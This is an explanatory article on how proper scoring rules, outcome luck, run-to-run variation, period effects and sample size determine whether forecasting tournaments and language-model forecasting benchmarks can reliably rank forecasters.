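# Separating skill from luck when scoring AI forecasters and forecasts about AI

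## What a forecast score measures and where luck enters

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 1, that an event will happen by some date. Meteorologists issue such forecasts every day, as do members of public forecasting sites, who answer questions about elections, wars and inflation. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, increasingly issue them too. When the date arrives, the question *resolves* as yes or no. The organisers of forecasting tournaments and AI benchmarks then score each forecast against the outcome, average the scores and rank the forecasters.

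How well such a ranking reflects ability depends on how much of a score comes from the forecaster and how much comes from the questions, chance, and the months in which the questions happened to resolve. Separating these influences starts with how the scores are calculated.

### Two scores on one example

The *Brier score*, from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80% and Ben puts it at 60%. If it rains, Ann's Brier score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and her log score is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The table gives the other scores and includes two extreme forecasters for comparison.

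| Forecast of rain | Brier if it rains | Brier if dry | Log if it rains | Log if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Ben, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score. Some tournaments double the Brier score and some authors flip its sign, so 0.25, 0.5 and −0.25 can all describe the same performance.

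Forecasters can receive the infinite score in the table in practice. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a football prediction contest in the mathematics department at the University of York. After the department switched to log scores, some players put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished with a score of minus infinity (higher scores are better in that contest).

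### Why honest forecasts do best

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate that the plain distance would create. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Under plain distance, an honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30. Under the Brier score, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest for any report, compared with 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

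A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly* proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

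The incentive to report honest probabilities applies to the expected score, and it can disappear when only first place wins a prize. MacKay notes that players in second or third place with a few matches left have a better chance of winning if they overstate their probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning.

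Proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 3%. In expectation, the Brier score favours 0.1% because it is closer to 1% in absolute terms. The log score favours 3% because it heavily penalises an estimate ten times too low when the event happens. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) saw the difference in practice in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, where they trained copies of one language model on five proper rules. The copies trained on the Brier and log scores each did best on their own rule, though by small margins.

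### The question's share and the forecaster's share

Write p for the true probability of the event and q for the forecast. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question, so the forecaster can't lower it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's error. The log score splits in the same way, with different formulas for the two terms.

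The forecaster's own error usually makes up only a small part of the score. Being 10 percentage points off adds 0.01 to the expected score, so on a 50/50 question a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.25 and one who is 10 points off has 0.26. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament of 100 questions whose true probabilities run evenly from 5% to 95%. A contestant who always states the true probability averages 0.1675 per question, all of it due to the uncertainty of the questions.

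If two forecasters answer the same question, p(1 − p) is the same in both expected scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Careful comparisons therefore use the *loss differential*, which is forecaster A's score minus forecaster B's on the same question. It is negative when A did better.

### A probability nobody observes

In practice p is never known, although all of this treats it as known. A question resolves once, to 1 or 0, and no later measurement reveals whether the chance was 60% or 80%. Even the meaning of p is not obvious for a one-off event such as a presidential runoff. Someone with access to every ballot on the evening of the vote could put the probability at 0 or 1, but someone with only the newspapers from a month earlier could not.

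"Skill" therefore has to be defined relative to the information available at the time. Here it means how close a forecaster's probabilities come to the best ones attainable with that information, averaged over the range of periods the forecaster might face. Scores don't measure this directly, so it has to be estimated, with some error.

Simulation partly solves this problem. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused computer-generated worlds, gave 24 language models a written report on each, and asked for forecasts. They then replayed each world 1,000 times with fresh random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurred is a good estimate of its true probability, so they could score the squared difference between the forecast and that probability. In one of the worlds, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, this error averaged 0.141 on questions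 of middling probability, equivalent to always being about 38 percentage points off. The best model's error was 0.103, higher than the 0.074 from using the frequency of similar events in other games as the forecast.

The definition of p causes trouble even here. The replays start from the complete state of the simulated world, but the models saw only a text summary, so an error of zero may have been impossible. That cannot explain all of the shortfall, at least in the epidemic simulator that Lee and colleagues also used, because a textbook epidemic formula given only the written report beat 17 of the 24 models.

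Real events can't be replayed, so analysts group a forecaster's predictions by the probability given. They take all the 30% forecasts, for example, and count how often the event happened. The forecaster is *calibrated* if the actual frequency in each group is close to the forecast probability. *Resolution* is the spread of the groups' actual frequencies around the overall frequency, which shows how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. The average Brier score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus the *uncertainty* of the whole set, f(1 − f), where f is the share of questions that resolved yes.

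Calibration alone is a weak test. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right; the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

Better forecasts can look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is exactly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

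### Three sources of luck

The split into p(1 − p) and (q − p)² describes expected scores. Actual scores vary around them, and the most familiar reason is *outcome luck*, the way individual uncertain questions happen to resolve. Someone who says 60% on an even question scores 0.16 or 0.36 with equal chance. MacKay notes that the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that the 10-point error adds to the expected score. A forecaster who always says 50% has no outcome luck and scores 0.25 every time. In Aldous's simulated tournament, the perfect forecaster's average over 100 questions still has a standard deviation of about 0.018. Outcome luck shrinks as independent questions accumulate, but sample-size formulas are needed to tell whether a few hundred are enough.

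AI systems add *run-to-run luck*. A language model usually composes its answer by drawing words at random from probabilities that it computes, so the same model with the same question can give 55% on one run and 65% on the next. How large is this? It varies a good deal between systems:

- Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, put 150 questions about whether cancer trials would run to completion to four models, six times each. The typical forecast moved by about 2 percentage points. But one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the trials.
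- In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), five full runs of a forecasting system on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket gave an average standard deviation of about 4 points per question.
- In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search cut the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142.
- *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that pools several model runs, gives 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten.

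The two averaging results also indicate the size of the noise. If forecasts vary between runs with variance v, the noise adds v to the expected Brier score, and averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of it. An improvement of 0.010 then implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly 10 percentage points, and an improvement of 0.0042 implies roughly 7. These figures are larger than Fezzi's because squaring gives most of the weight to the few questions on which the answers vary widely between runs.

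Only part of this is luck. The average penalty, v, is a lasting defect of the system and counts against its skill. The luck is in which run the organisers happened to score. This luck averages out slowly. *AIA Forecaster* reports that single-run scores were highly variable even when averaged over 1,610 questions.

*Period luck* is harder to reduce, because adding questions from the same evaluation window does not average it out. Suppose a tournament asks each year about coups, defaults and market crashes. In four years out of five, 10% of the questions resolve yes. In the other year 40% do, and nobody can predict which year that will be. The best attainable forecast is then 16% on every question. One forecaster always says 10% and another always says 20%. Over many years the 20% forecaster does slightly better, with an expected score of 0.136 against 0.138. But in a year when 10% resolve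 yes, the 10% forecaster has the better expected score, 0.09 against 0.10, and adding questions from that year makes it more likely that the tournament ranks the two in the wrong order.

Real test periods have hidden common causes of this kind. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 as of September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster that treats one result as certain has about an even chance of being right, and if it guesses right, it will score much better on those questions than an honest forecaster that averages over both results. They suggest testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single election or pandemic affects all of them.

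That remedy is hard to get for AI systems. A language model may have been trained on the outcome of anything that happened before its *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data should contain no events. In Fezzi's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the designs of 675 past cancer trials, with names and numbers removed, and produced the exact registry number for 69% of them. Fair questions must therefore resolve after the cutoff, preferably by a few months because stated cutoffs are unreliable. They must also resolve before newer models make the result stale, which usually leaves a short and recent window.

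### Why raw scores from different years do not compare

Since p(1 − p) makes up most of a typical Brier score, a change in the questions can easily affect the score more than a change in the forecaster. In MacKay's weather example, someone who always quotes the local frequency of rain scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Difficulty also varies from year to year. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025), which studies forecasts of numerical series, uses the term "predictability drift" for the way a single task alternates between easier and harder periods.

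*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025, and all six models had better raw scores on the later half. Claude Opus's Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193. But the uncertainty of the questions, which is the Brier score of a constant forecast at each period's overall frequency, fell by more, from 0.233 to 0.215. Claude Opus's advantage over that constant forecast therefore shrank from 0.026 to 0.022, with better calibration but worse resolution.

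Two of the six were Qwen models, whose training data ended in October 2023, so it should not have covered either half of the questions. The models did not change between the halves, but their scores still improved by 0.030 and 0.021.

The time between forecast and resolution also affects the score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a benchmark built on live prediction markets, notes that an outcome can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before the end. The benchmark's organisers compare forecasts with the market price at the same moment and drop those made in the last three hours.

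Dividing by a baseline does not make the scores fully comparable. An error of 10 percentage points worsens the score by 0.01 in both the rainy place and the dry one, but that is 4% of the first baseline and 11% of the second, so the rescaled score exaggerates differences between forecasters where the questions are easy. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and different frequencies. Leaderboards that do so anyway rely on a difficulty adjustment, an estimate of how hard each question was, which has its own errors.

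## How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

When two forecasters answer the same questions, neither gets easier ones, so the gap between their average scores comes from skill and luck. Luck in the outcomes averages out as the number of questions grows, and a short calculation shows how fast. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Real questions often share causes, and a comparison then needs more questions than the formulas give.

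### The noise on one question

Let p be the true probability of an event, and let a and b be the probabilities that forecasters A and B give it. Write X for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The loss differential is

d = (a − X)² − (b − X)² = (a² − b²) − 2X(a − b).

The first term is fixed once both forecasts are in, so all the luck is in the second. X has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying it by 2(a − b) multiplies the variance by the square of that number. Therefore

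variance of d = 4p(1 − p)(a − b)².

In the earlier example, Ann put the chance of rain at 80% and Ben put it at 60%. If it rains, Ann's Brier score is 0.12 lower (better) than Ben's, and if it stays dry, hers is 0.28 higher. If the true chance is 80%, Ann's skill gives her an average advantage of 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04. On a single question, luck varies that advantage with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is four times the average.

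In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove the same formula for a benchmark that compares AI agents with prediction-market prices. They point out that an agent that copies the market price has a differential of zero on every question, so the comparison gives no information about its skill.

### From noise to a number of questions

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. An organiser who wants to show that A is better than B has to limit two risks: declaring a winner when the two are equally good, and missing a real difference. By convention the first risk is 5%. The second is often 20%, which means a statistical power of 80%.

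Each risk corresponds to a number of standard deviations. Luck alone puts A ahead by more than z₁ = 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time. To clear that bar with 80% probability, the true gap has to exceed it by another z₂ = 0.84. If Δ is the true gap in expected Brier score, Δ must equal z₁ + z₂ standard deviations of the average. Solving for n gives

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · 4p(1 − p)(a − b)² / Δ².

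Suppose every event has a 50% chance and the two forecasts are always 15 percentage points apart. Then 4p(1 − p) is 1, (a − b)² is 0.0225 and (z₁ + z₂)² is about 6.18, so n is roughly 0.139/Δ². For a true gap of 0.02, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 348 questions are needed. Halving the gap quadruples that number. The table applies the same formula to stricter standards. A two-sided test is appropriate when nobody has said in advance which forecaster should be better.

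| True gap in Brier score | Errors that would produce it (percentage points) | One-sided test, 80% power | Two-sided test, 80% power | Two-sided test, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.5 and 17.5 | 155 | 200 | 260 |
| 0.02 | 1 and 14 | 350 | 440 | 590 |
| 0.01 | 4 and 11 | 1,400 | 1,770 | 2,360 |
| 0.005 | 6 and 9 | 5,600 | 7,060 | 9,460 |

Events with a 50% chance are the noisiest. If the true probabilities run evenly from 5% to 95%, as in Aldous's simulated tournament, 4p(1 − p) averages 0.67, so all these numbers fall by a third. Detecting a gap of 0.01 still takes more than 900 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives a similar figure of more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

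### Why the two should answer the same questions

The formula assumes that A and B forecast the same events. If they forecast different ones, the luck they would have shared no longer cancels. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% every day, Ann always says 80%, and Ben always says 60%. If they forecast separate sets of days, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of their variances, 0.0576 + 0.0064 = 0.064, compared with 0.0256 on shared days. They would need 2.5 times as many days to measure the gap with the same precision. If Ben said 75% instead of 60%, they would need 61 times as many, because similar forecasters have nearly the same luck on shared days, and most of it cancels.

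When forecasters answer different questions, they can also choose easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that forecasters can protect their average Brier score by avoiding uncertain questions. To protect an average of 0.16, a forecaster should skip every event whose chance lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know the chance exactly.

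A recent test of AI models shows how much pairing can help. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and then scored several models on them. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149 (95% confidence interval 0.141 to 0.157), and the smaller GPT-5 Mini had 0.155 (0.146 to 0.163). The intervals overlap heavily, which might suggest a tie.

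But each interval describes one model's score alone, including the luck that both models shared. To compare the models, Bosse and colleagues used the *bootstrap*. They drew 1,499 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, rescored both models on the draw, and repeated this 10,000 times. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of the draws. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.0025 for the gap, whereas the two separate intervals imply 0.006. Without pairing, the same precision would have required between five and six times as many questions. The models were also well suited to pairing because both worked from the same research notes.

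The same team tested whether Gemini 3 Pro forecasts better after an agent has split each question into three to five smaller ones. On 500 questions, the score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This gap is larger than the one between the two GPT-5 models, but the evidence for it is weaker because the test used only a third as many questions. The new method scored better in 94.4% of the bootstrap draws. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, although it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold even in a one-sided test. The agents also researched the smaller questions two days after the main ones, so some of the gain may come from more recent news.

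### Why similar forecasters are hard to rank

Similar forecasters take the most questions to rank, even though pairing removes the most noise when comparing them. As their forecasts get closer, the noise shrinks in proportion to the difference between the forecasts, but the gap in skill usually shrinks with the square of that difference.

If A always gives the true probability and B is always off by e, the expected gap is e² and the formula becomes n = 6.18 · 4p(1 − p)/e². For events with a 50% chance, an error of 20 percentage points takes about 155 questions to detect, 10 points about 620, 5 points about 2,500, and 2 points about 15,500.

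A few dozen questions can be enough to tell two forecasters apart even when their forecasts are almost identical, if both are wrong in the same direction. The expected gap equals |a − b| · |a + b − 2p|, so for a given difference between the forecasts, it grows as their midpoint moves away from the true probability, p. If A says 70% and B says 72% on a long series of events that each have a 50% chance, both are badly wrong, but A is always slightly closer. About 35 questions then give 80% power. Competent forecasters rarely differ so consistently. A is a little closer on some questions and B on others, so their advantages mostly cancel, but luck still affects their scores on every question.

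### A lead can be real long before anyone can prove it

The better forecaster is often ahead well before the lead is statistically significant. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster with one who is always 10 points off on events with a 50% chance. The weaker forecaster's expected penalty is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average penalty falls to 0.01, so the weaker forecaster needs one standard deviation of luck to finish ahead, which happens 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, it takes two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. The perfect forecaster therefore leads 84% of the time after 100 questions, but needs about 620 for an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead.

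*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Bosse, 2023) found much the same in simulations that used the log score and more varied questions. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. One simulated forecaster reported them exactly, and others added random noise. With 100 questions, a standard test on the paired scores detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time.

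In real contests nobody knows p, but anyone with the forecasts can still calculate a limit on the noise. MacKay notes that because 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the standard deviation of the gap between two average scores is at most δ/√n, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two sets of forecasts. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2012) provides the theory for putting confidence intervals on such gaps without knowing the true probabilities.

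For forecasters who typically differ by 10 points over 100 questions, the ceiling is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won a contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over a colleague who had submitted bookmakers' odds. Applying this rule of thumb to the contest, MacKay concludes that the winner probably got lucky and that the leading players could be ranked only to within three to five places.

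A reader of *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* objected that a difference too small to show up after 100 questions may be too small to matter. Bosse replied that being consistently 10 points off does matter, even though it is hard to detect.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) gives the objection some support. One of its examples is a choice, months ahead, between an outdoor and an indoor venue for a wedding. The indoor venue is better if the chance of rain is above some threshold, so a wrong forecast does harm only if it and the true chance fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Both the probability of this and the resulting loss grow roughly in proportion to the error, so the expected loss grows with the square of the error, as the Brier penalty does. A 5-point error then causes about a quarter of the expected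 loss of a 10-point error. But Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences, where small errors can do great harm. For such events, a difference between forecasters that hundreds of questions fail to reveal could still matter a great deal.

### Contests with hundreds of entrants

Most tournaments have many more than two entrants, which makes the winner a less reliable guide to who is best. Aldous simulated this with the 100-question tournament described earlier. A contestant with an error of 10 points is equally likely to forecast 10 points too high or 10 points too low on each question. The table shows how often the more accurate of two contestants gets the better score.

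| Error of the more accurate contestant | Rival's error: 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points | 25 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 73% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 points | | 77% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 points | | | 78% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 15 points | | | | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| 20 points | | | | | 76% | 91% |
| 25 points | | | | | | 73% |

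A forecaster with a 5-point advantage wins about three times in four, and one with a 10-point advantage wins about nine times in ten. Aldous then entered 300 contestants at once, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The best contestants all give nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score and are in effect a single entrant. Those whose probabilities are off by around 10 percentage points do slightly worse on average, but their forecasts differ from each other. In such a large group, some contestants will by chance have erred mostly in the direction of what happened.

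Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance, adding up the scores instead of averaging them. A perfect forecaster always totals 25. Contestants whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points total 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and those off by 20 total 29, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Among hundreds of contestants, some will do three standard deviations better than their average, so the winning total is around 23, better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

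Sport is different because forecasting errors there nearly always worsen the expected score. But when the true chance is 50%, a forecast of 60% still scores better than a forecast of 50% about half the time.

This result may not carry over to real tournaments, because it depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous shifted the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, although the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might expect. Real forecasters may well be in this range. In the simulated game worlds of ForecastBench-Sim, the best language model was typically about 32 points off on questions of middling probability.

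Aldous also doubts the assumption that errors are independent between contestants. People who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, so real contestants produce fewer of the possible combinations of lucky errors than simulated ones do.

*Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (Lopez and Matthews, 2014) avoids this second problem by using forecasts that people submitted to a real contest. Lopez and Matthews had won the contest, which had 433 entries and used the log score on 63 college basketball games. They assumed that their winning probabilities were exactly right, simulated the tournament 10,000 times, and rescored every entry. Their entry came first in only 12% of the simulations and reached the top ten in 44%. A 12% chance of winning is about 50 times the 1 in 433 chance of a random draw, but it means that even a perfect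 forecaster would usually lose. When the true probabilities were instead assumed to be the median of the top ten entries, the winning entry's chance of coming first fell to about 2%.

These results are less discouraging for an organiser who needs a good forecaster but not the best one. In Aldous's tournament, the 100th most accurate contestant is off by about 10 percentage points, so their expected Brier score is only 0.01 worse than perfect. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that with m honest contestants, 2 ln(m/r)/g² independent questions are enough for the top scorer to be within g of the best expected Brier score with probability at least 1 − r.

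The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants. For a margin of 0.02 and 95% certainty, it is about 18,400 with two contestants and 43,500 with 300, so 150 times as many contestants require only 2.4 times as many questions. Both figures are far above the 350 in the sample-size table because the guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't use similarities between the forecasts, so their ratio is more informative than either figure alone.

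### Testing many entrants at once

Significance tests have the same problem as prizes. Suppose 20 AI systems are each exactly as good as the market price, and an analyst tests each one against it at the 5% level. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one appears to beat the market is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 300 systems, about 15 would appear to beat it. The best score also exaggerates the skill of the system that earned it. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.01, the top scorer among 20 equally skilled systems will on average look 0.019 better than it is.

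The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises z₁ in the sample-size formula from 1.645 to 2.81 for 20 entrants and to 3.59 for 300. Detecting a true gap of 0.02, with forecasts 15 points apart, then takes about 750 questions for 20 entrants and 1,100 for 300, instead of 350. The correction is stricter than necessary when entrants share much of their luck, as AI systems with similar training probably do. Aldous says this correlation makes a valid test quite complicated.

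A lead is also weaker evidence if the analyst chose the comparison after seeing the results. Bosse and colleagues expected larger models to beat smaller ones from the same family, so comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 Mini counts as a single test. Luck alone would produce so clear a lead roughly 1% of the time. Their five model combinations form ten pairs, and if they had picked this pair after looking at all ten, the corrected figure would be about 9%.

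Developers can also enter the same contest more than once. The basketball contest allowed each team two entries and counted only the better one. In the replays that treated Lopez and Matthews's winning entry as the truth, their other entry came first another 4% of the time. Their two entries were very similar, and a pair that differed more would have covered more of the possible outcomes.

### Exaggerating to win

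Luck matters so much in short contests that forecasters can sometimes improve their chances of winning by making riskier forecasts. Frongillo and colleagues give an example with a single event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't. She would have an even chance of winning if she said 0% or 100% instead.

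The example is extreme, but Frongillo and colleagues mention that the winner of a large 2017 basketball forecasting contest admitted to skewing their predictions.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much a contestant can gain by distorting their forecasts. In their first contest, a perfect forecaster faced 30 others on five questions about numerical quantities. Each contestant submitted a probability curve for each answer and scored well if the curve was high at the true value. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one of the five curves by the best amount, and 17.3% when distorting two. Distorting a single curve helped much less when the contest had about ten questions or more.

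They also ran a contest on ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times, with four kinds of contestant:

- ten skilled forecasters who reported honestly
- ten equally skilled forecasters who made all their forecasts somewhat more extreme
- five equally skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved it to 0% or 100% at random
- ten unskilled forecasters with much larger errors

The five who gambled on a single question were the most likely to reach the top five, followed by the unskilled, then those who exaggerated everything, and finally the honest skilled forecasters. On the question closest to 50%, the expected penalty is about 0.25 for an honest forecast and only 0.5 for a blind guess, which has an even chance of a perfect score on that question.

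The effect persisted in a longer contest with 100 contestants and 30 numerical questions. A perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while individual contestants in some of the less accurate groups did so about 15% of the time.

Organisers can remove some opportunities to exaggerate. MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first match, so that players near the top can't adjust their risks to the standings. This solves only part of the problem, because the contestants in these simulations gained from exaggerating without seeing any standings. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes over much larger sets of questions, or by a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets.

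Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, builds on the lottery idea with a mechanism that rewards honest reports. For each question, one randomly drawn contestant gets a point, and better forecasts have a somewhat higher chance of winning it. The contestant with the most points wins. But the draws add luck. Even a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants has at most a 2% chance of getting the point on any question. By the formulas in Frongillo and colleagues, about 440,000 questions are enough to guarantee, with 95% certainty, a winner within 0.1 of the best expected Brier score. If everyone is honest, choosing the contestant with the best total score needs only about 1,500.

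Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise borrowed from machine learning. The organiser draws the winner at random, with chances that rise gradually as a contestant's total score improves, so a small change in one forecast only slightly changes the chance of winning. Contestants may still report forecasts that differ from what they believe, but only slightly, and the number of questions needed again grows with the logarithm of the number of contestants.

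## How rare events and shared shocks distort scores

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that questions are independent, so they leave out period luck. For example, a banking crisis can settle questions about share prices, interest rates and elections at once, and a forecaster whose habits happen to suit a crisis gains on all of them.

### Luck within a window and between windows

Suppose forecasters A and B answer n questions in each of T evaluation windows. The loss differential on a question then has three parts: the long-run gap between A and B, a shift that is the same for every question in that window, and luck specific to the question. Let τ be the standard deviation of the shift and σ the standard deviation of the question's own luck. The overall average contains T independent shifts and nT independent pieces of question luck, so

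variance of the average loss differential = τ²/T + σ²/(nT).

The new quantity, τ, measures how much relative accuracy varies from window to window. In the earlier example of two forecasters who always say 10% and 20%, the expected differential is −0.01 in an ordinary year and +0.05 in a bad one, which makes τ about 0.024.

The table uses τ = 0.02 and σ = 0.15. This σ is for forecasts 15 percentage points apart on events with a 50% chance. The last column gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the actual questions.

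| Windows | Questions per window | Total questions | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.025 | 37 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.021 | 50 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 57 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.0125 | 147 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 0.009 | 282 |

If the 400 questions were independent, the standard error would be 0.0075. It is 0.021 when they all come from one window and 0.0125 when they come from four. Asking 10,000 questions in the single window barely reduces the standard error, because extra questions shrink only the σ² term and the standard error cannot fall below τ.

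This means a contest has to run longer. Detecting a true gap of 0.02 took about 350 independent questions. With τ = 0.02 and 100 questions per window, it takes ten windows, or 1,000 questions. Even with unlimited questions in each window, it takes seven windows. For the 10% and 20% forecasters, the true gap is 0.002, so an organiser would need about 890 yearly tournaments, however many questions each contained.

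### What a window of questions is worth

Survey statisticians calculate the effective sample size by dividing the number of questions by the *design effect*, 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Here ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance that questions in the same window have in common. In the table ρ is only 0.017, but with 400 questions in a window the design effect is 8. As n grows, the effective sample size of one window approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is 57 here.

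Strongly correlated observations can be worth little more than one independent observation, however many are collected. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same answer ten times each. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt. For the most correlated model, doubling the number of ratings to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

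Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on AI benchmarks whose problems come in related groups. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, produces many variants of a school mathematics problem from each template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. On a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, results within a project were much less correlated, but a score on 40 tasks from two projects was still only about as precise as a score on 26 tasks drawn at random.

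An ordinary confidence interval doesn't reflect any of this. In Qiu's mathematics test, the 95% interval stayed about as wide when the problems came from fewer templates, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. A 95% interval that treats the 400 forecasting questions from one window as independent would, coincidentally, also contain the long-run gap about 51% of the time. Two equally skilled forecasters would therefore differ "significantly" in about half of such contests.

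The data from a single window can't reveal the problem either, because estimating τ requires comparing several windows. When Qiu drew all the programming tasks from one project and resampled whole projects to allow for the grouping, the intervals never contained the true score. Estimating the correlation from the public results of ten earlier AI systems and widening the intervals accordingly brought coverage to about 95%. A tournament organiser could likewise estimate τ from previous tournaments, but the estimate would be too low if those all fell in calm years.

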